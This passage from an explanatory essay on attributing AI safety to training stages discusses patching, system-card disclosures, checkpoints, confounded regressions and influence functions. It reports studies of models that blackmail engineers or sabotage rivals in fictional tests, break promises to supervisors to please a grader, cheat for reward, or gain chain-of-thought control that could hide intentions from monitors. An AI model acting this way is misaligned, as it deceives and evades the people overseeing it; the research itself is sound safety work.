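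A less disruptive replacement value also helps. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that accept both images and text, sets neurons to their average value on safe requests, because setting them to zero can cause changes unrelated to safety. It compares the effect with that of 300 control neurons and repeats the search to find backup neurons.

The choice of mediator is harder to check. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the options, which include whole layers, single neurons and directions that combine many neurons. Neurons are easy to find and patch but may not correspond to any idea a person would recognise. Directions can correspond more closely to ideas, but finding them usually takes a classifier or other additional tool. In the paper's example, a refusal might depend on a concept of toxicity or merely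 on the mention of a particular demographic group. A direction found by comparing toxic and harmless text could contain both, and an accurate patch would then give their combined effect.

The outcome also needs to be chosen carefully. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) patched between ten pairs of safer and riskier models and found that late layers contributed strongly to each model's judgement of how its own safety had changed. This helps to locate the judgement, but the safer behaviour could form in a different part of the network.

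Some researchers measure internal variables without setting them. In *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models*, Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) deleted a small part of a model's weights and studied the damage to its reasoning. When they added two measures of attention to a regression, the coefficient for the deletion shrank by 46%. They call this result descriptive rather than causal because they had not randomised the mediators, and unmeasured causes might influence them. The 46% is therefore not a causal estimate of how much of the damage attention mediated.

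Patching could replace that regression only if researchers knew what to patch. One of the two measures was entropy, which describes how widely a head spreads its attention. Many attention patterns that could lead to different answers have the same entropy, so "setting entropy to its earlier value" is not a single intervention. Copying the full attention pattern would be well defined, but it would give the effect of the whole pattern, not of entropy alone.

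## Evidence from finished models and single training runs

Patching requires a model's weights, and crossed experiments require new training runs. People judging a deployed model usually can't do either, since they have only the finished product and whatever its developer has published. If nobody varied the components separately, attribution has to rely on the developer's disclosures, saved checkpoints, comparisons between models, or estimates of how different training data would have changed the model.

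### What developers disclose

O'Brien and colleagues (2025) observed that AI companies mention filtering their training data but don't give precise details. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, who worked on the study, attributes this secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

In September 2026, companies were still vague about how they filtered training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists keyword rules and classifiers among the methods that may remove illegal content. It doesn't give the amount removed, the thresholds or any measured effects. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model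 Card*, which covers an older model, lists pornographic and violent material among the content Google filters case by case.

Such descriptions could cover filters with opposite effects. Chen and colleagues tested classifiers for weapons-related text on synthetic documents, and a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, slightly ahead of a much smaller classifier. They then pretrained models on the filtered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone lowered accuracy on dangerous questions, as described earlier, but filtering with the small classifier and then the prompted model slightly raised it. A developer could truthfully describe either filter as "classification". The models were experimental, so the results don't show what filtering contributed to any released version of Claude.

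System cards can be more informative about safeguards that a developer can switch off after training. OpenAI tested its models on computer tasks designed to provoke mistakes such as unauthorised purchases, with and without a written policy on when to ask for the user's approval. The table gives the share of tasks with a misaligned outcome.

| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
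| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 3.0% |

The policy prevented 10.8 misaligned outcomes per 100 tasks in Sol and 0.4 in Astra. Astra had fewer misaligned outcomes to prevent, but the relative reduction was also smaller, at 12% compared with 57% in Sol. OpenAI trained Astra to take care over consequential actions, so the policy may largely repeat what the model had already learned. The experiment identifies the policy's effect in each model, but not the cause of the 15.4-point difference between the models without the policy.

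Anthropic also keeps "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and gives outside testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Comparing the rates of harmful answers with and without harmlessness training would come close to measuring that training's effect, if the helpful-only version had not received extra training to comply. Both versions would share the same pretraining data, so the comparison couldn't measure the effect of filtering that data.

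### Component results from a developer

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged rivals in fictional scenarios, and which changes to training prevented this.

One successful change was to train on a small set of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. Claude wrote these conversations in several steps, and in the last step it rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for the model. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on the full set lowered its average rate of misaligned actions from 22% to about 1%. The rate was 2% without the step that revised the prompts and 19% without the final rewriting step.

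By this measure, the final rewriting accounts for 18 of the 21 points. But nobody tested rewriting without the other steps, so the result doesn't show whether it would work as well on cruder prompts and first drafts.

Kutasov and colleagues also followed four versions of a smaller model through reinforcement learning:

- ordinary fine-tuning only
- documents about Anthropic's principles, then ordinary fine-tuning
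- the same documents, then high-quality fine-tuning on harmlessness
- the same documents, then high-quality fine-tuning on questions about the model's values

No version had high-quality fine-tuning without the documents. The results can therefore show what better fine-tuning adds to the documents, but not what it would achieve alone or whether their effects overlap. The first two versions were each tested before and after reinforcement learning, which covers all four combinations of the documents and reinforcement learning. This design can support the findings Kutasov and colleagues report, that the documents' benefit persisted after reinforcement learning and that the two interacted positively.

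The same runs are weaker evidence about what caused the original blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations: safety training that rewarded the wrong behaviour, harmful side effects of training for other abilities, and gaps in safety training that left the model to fall back on patterns from pretraining. They favour the third, partly because alignment improved during reinforcement learning even in the baseline version. But these runs used only environments aimed at harmlessness. The improvement therefore counts against the first explanation but is little evidence about the second, which concerns environments the runs left out.

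### Checkpoints along one run

If a developer saves the model between stages, anyone with the checkpoints can measure how much a safety score changed during each stage. That change is the stage's effect given everything that came before it. In the earlier invented example, a developer who filtered and then tuned would see only the fall from 36% to 10% during tuning. They couldn't estimate the effect of filtering from the checkpoints, because none would come from a model trained without it.

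The changes between checkpoints reflect only one order of adding the stages, so they aren't a complete division of the credit, even though they always add up to the overall change. The other orders matter even though nobody can run preference tuning before pretraining, because a developer deciding whether to drop an early stage needs to know how the later ones would work without it. No checkpoint from the original run can show that.

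Many things change together even within a single training stage. OpenAI found that during reinforcement learning, Astra became better at controlling its *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before answering. This ability could help a model hide its intentions from a monitor. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the chain of thought directly, and quite confident that the network's design was not responsible. The checkpoints show when the ability grew, but OpenAI is still investigating which part of the training caused it.

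Measurements over a run can also change meaning when they cover only some of the model's answers. OpenAI tracks how often Astra seems to behave well because it has reasoned about being watched, counting only attempts that a grader judged aligned. It notes that the share of attempts judged aligned also changes during training. Suppose that early in a run 40 of 100 attempts are aligned, 10 of them because of such reasoning, and that later the figures are 80 and 12. The rate falls from 25% to 15% although the behaviour has become more common, because training has changed which attempts are counted. The death rates among surviving patients in the prostate cancer trial have the same problem.

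### A reinforcement learning run at four points

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) got more evidence from a single training run by running an experiment at each checkpoint. They tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to pursue whatever its *grader*, the automatic process that scores its answers, seems to reward. A model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues what its developer intended will behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

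They therefore gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One copy trained on invented articles and memos in which the grader rewards completing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other trained on documents with these preferences reversed. Both faced a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish only by breaking the promise. The models came from early and late in a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for ability, without safety training. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise.

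| Checkpoint | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The experimenters set the beliefs, so each row is a controlled comparison, while the comparison between rows is an ordinary before-and-after one. The late model broke its promise 47 points more often than the early one when it believed the grader wanted the task done, but 15 points less often when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Whether further reinforcement learning made this model more or less honest therefore depends on what the model thinks the grader rewards.

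The pattern recurred in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports. Both tests used the same fine-tuned copies, so any quirks of their fine-tuning would affect both results. A broader experiment on three coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, used 36 fine-tuned copies of each of four checkpoints. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the preference for the grader over users, leadership or a fictional EU law grew during the run. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets, but results were mixed on the other two.

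Preferences between the other authorities changed much less, which Højmark and colleagues take as a sign that the trend is specific to the grader. This comparison alone can't exclude every alternative. If later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better, a slight existing preference for the grader would become more visible, but no preference would appear between users and leadership if the model was indifferent between them. Højmark and colleagues separately examined this possibility and the effect of longer reasoning, and concluded that neither adequately explained the rise.

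The best-supported conclusion is that the reinforcement learning between these checkpoints made this model more responsive to its grader, given its pretraining and other earlier training. The run can't show whether the coding tasks, flaws in the grading or simply the amount of training caused the change. It also doesn't show how much of the tendency would remain after safety training.

Two other pairs of models isolate the effect of one kind of training more directly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to cheat for reward. On one style feature, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 points in the original gpt-oss and 86 in the cheating version. For Kimi, it was 2 and 15. The increase was about four times as large for gpt-oss, but this difference may not be due to the starting models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by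 Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes that Redwood judged the Kimi version to have learned to cheat less thoroughly.

### What open model families add

With open models such as Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon, anyone can measure the change in safety at each published stage. Comparing those changes between model families is less useful. If fine-tuning improved safety more in one family, the reason could be its place in the training sequence, the fine-tuning examples, the pretraining or the size of the model.

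More usefully, these releases let outsiders train the missing versions. Someone could take Olmo 3 as it was before preference tuning and apply the published reinforcement learning directly, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. Comparing the result with the official model would show what preference tuning contributes to the finished model. A version with different pretraining data would still require a new pretraining run.

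### Comparing released models

A regression across many released models might seem to avoid the need for new runs. Let F be 1 if a model had filtering and P be 1 if it had preference tuning, and suppose that

rate of harmful answers = a + b × F + c × P + d × F × P.

If half the models have neither measure and average 40%, and the other half have both and average 10%, the data determine only that a = 40 and b + c + d = −30. The following explanations fit equally well.

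| Explanation | Filtering (b) | Preference tuning (c) | Interaction (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering did everything | −30 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuning did everything | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| The earlier invented example | −4 | −30 | +4 |

Statistical software typically drops the redundant terms and assigns the whole −30 to the one that remains. More models of the same two kinds would make the −30 more precise but wouldn't show how to divide it among the terms. Models with filtering alone would determine b, but c and d would still be inseparable.

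A few exceptions to the pattern don't help much either. In a regression with two components and no interaction, a correlation of r between them multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1 / (1 − r²). At a correlation of 0.95, a researcher needs about ten times as many models to get the same precision as with uncorrelated components. Models from the same company also share data and methods, so thirty models from three companies may provide little more information than three models would.

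To separate the components' effects, researchers would need several models with each combination of components, and the choice of combination would have to be unrelated to other causes of safety. The second requirement is hard to meet because developers react to problems, as Anthropic did when it strengthened its safety training after finding blackmail in Claude 4. Drugs can look harmful because doctors give them to the sickest patients, and safety measures could similarly look ineffective because developers apply them to the models with the worst problems. The isolation conditions that filled in the missing arms of the cigarette trial would not be enough here, because that trial also assigned its smokers at random.

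Vague disclosures also make the regression harder. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report some filtering, so a yes-or-no variable for it would be 1 for all three and couldn't explain any difference between their models. Outcome scores may not be comparable across models either. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, unlike Anthropic's other production models. Sonnet 4.5 scored near zero on blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 would look about equally safe in a regression on blackmail scores.

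The most useful releases for this purpose would be variants of one model that differ in a single measure.

### Natural experiments within a run

A training run contains a natural experiment, because the model is trained on each text at a particular step. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses this to estimate how much training on a text improves the model's prediction of that text. The method is *difference-in-differences*, which economists use to compare the change in a treated group with the change in an untreated one.

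Let Y(c, g) be how well a model predicts a text at checkpoint c if it trained on that text at step g, and let Y(c, ∞) be how well it would predict the text at c if it had never trained on it. Memorisation is the average of Y(c, g) − Y(c, ∞) over the texts the model trained on at step g. Y(c, ∞) is unobservable for those texts, so the method needs two assumptions.

1. **No anticipation:** just before step g, the model predicts these texts as well as it would if it were never going to train on them.
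2. **Parallel trends:** without training on them, its predictions of these texts would have improved as much on average as its predictions of texts it never trains on.

Memorisation is the improvement on the texts from step g minus the improvement on the unused texts over the same period. If the average score rises from 50 to 62 on the first group and from 50 to 55 on the second, the estimate is 12 − 5 = 7.

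The no-anticipation assumption is easier to defend here than in economics, where people may change their behaviour before a new law takes effect. A text can't affect a model before the model is trained on it. The parallel-trends assumption is plausible if the developer shuffled the texts at random, but doubtful for midtraining, where developers deliberately choose different texts from those used before.

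Applying the method to safety is harder, because a refusal example is supposed to change how the model responds to other prompts too. Suppose a developer introduces refusal training on biology first and on computer security later. In the first period, refusals on biology rise by 30 points, and refusals on security rise by 20 because the biology training generalises. Difference-in-differences would subtract the 20 from the 30 and estimate an effect of 10 points, although the training raised biology refusals by 30. This underestimate would grow as the training generalised better.

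### Predicting the effect of removing data

*Training-data attribution* estimates how a model would have differed without particular training examples. A common method, the *influence function*, starts from the finished model and asks how its weights would shift if one example counted slightly less. For a model with weights θ trained on n examples, the predicted change in an outcome f from removing example z is

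(1/n) × ∇f(θ)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇ℓ(z, θ).

Here ℓ is the training error on an example. The last factor is the direction the weights would move if z counted less, ignoring the other data. H⁻¹ corrects that direction for the other data, using the curvature of the average training error, and ∇f converts the resulting shift in weights into a change in the outcome.

The prediction is accurate for small changes but can fail for large ones. A toy model might have a single weight, which ends up equal to the share of toxic documents in its data. If 10 of 100 documents are toxic, the weight is 0.10, and adding up the influence estimates for those 10 predicts that removing them would lower it to 0.01, when the true value is 0. If 50 are toxic, the estimates predict a fall from 0.50 to 0.25, half the real fall to 0.

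Repetition causes a related problem. If fifty documents contain the same dangerous fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each has an influence near zero, and so does their sum. But removing all fifty, as filters are meant to do, could eliminate the knowledge.

The direct check is to retrain on different subsets of the data and compare the actual changes with the predicted ones. One document's effect is usually too small to distinguish from variation between random seeds, so these tests have to remove many documents at once. But if the subsets are random halves, about half the copies of each fact remain every time, so predictions could match the results well and still be wrong about a filter that removes every copy.

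It makes sense to use attribution to choose the data and retraining to measure the effect. Chen and colleagues suggest using influence functions, instead of a classifier, to find the pretraining examples that contribute most to dangerous abilities. They could then test the resulting filter with paired pretraining runs, as they did for their classifiers.

Attribution is much harder when training has several stages. The standard formula assumes that the final weights minimise the average error on one fixed dataset. After preference tuning, the weights no longer minimise the pretraining error, so the calculation would have to follow a pretraining document's effect through every later update. Zhang and colleagues' method for whole stages approximates this but leaves out interactions between stages.

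Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because the model produces its own training examples. Without a given pretraining document, the model might have made different attempts and received different rewards. The recorded run contains only the actual model's attempts, so finding out how different attempts would have changed the model requires rerunning the reinforcement learning.
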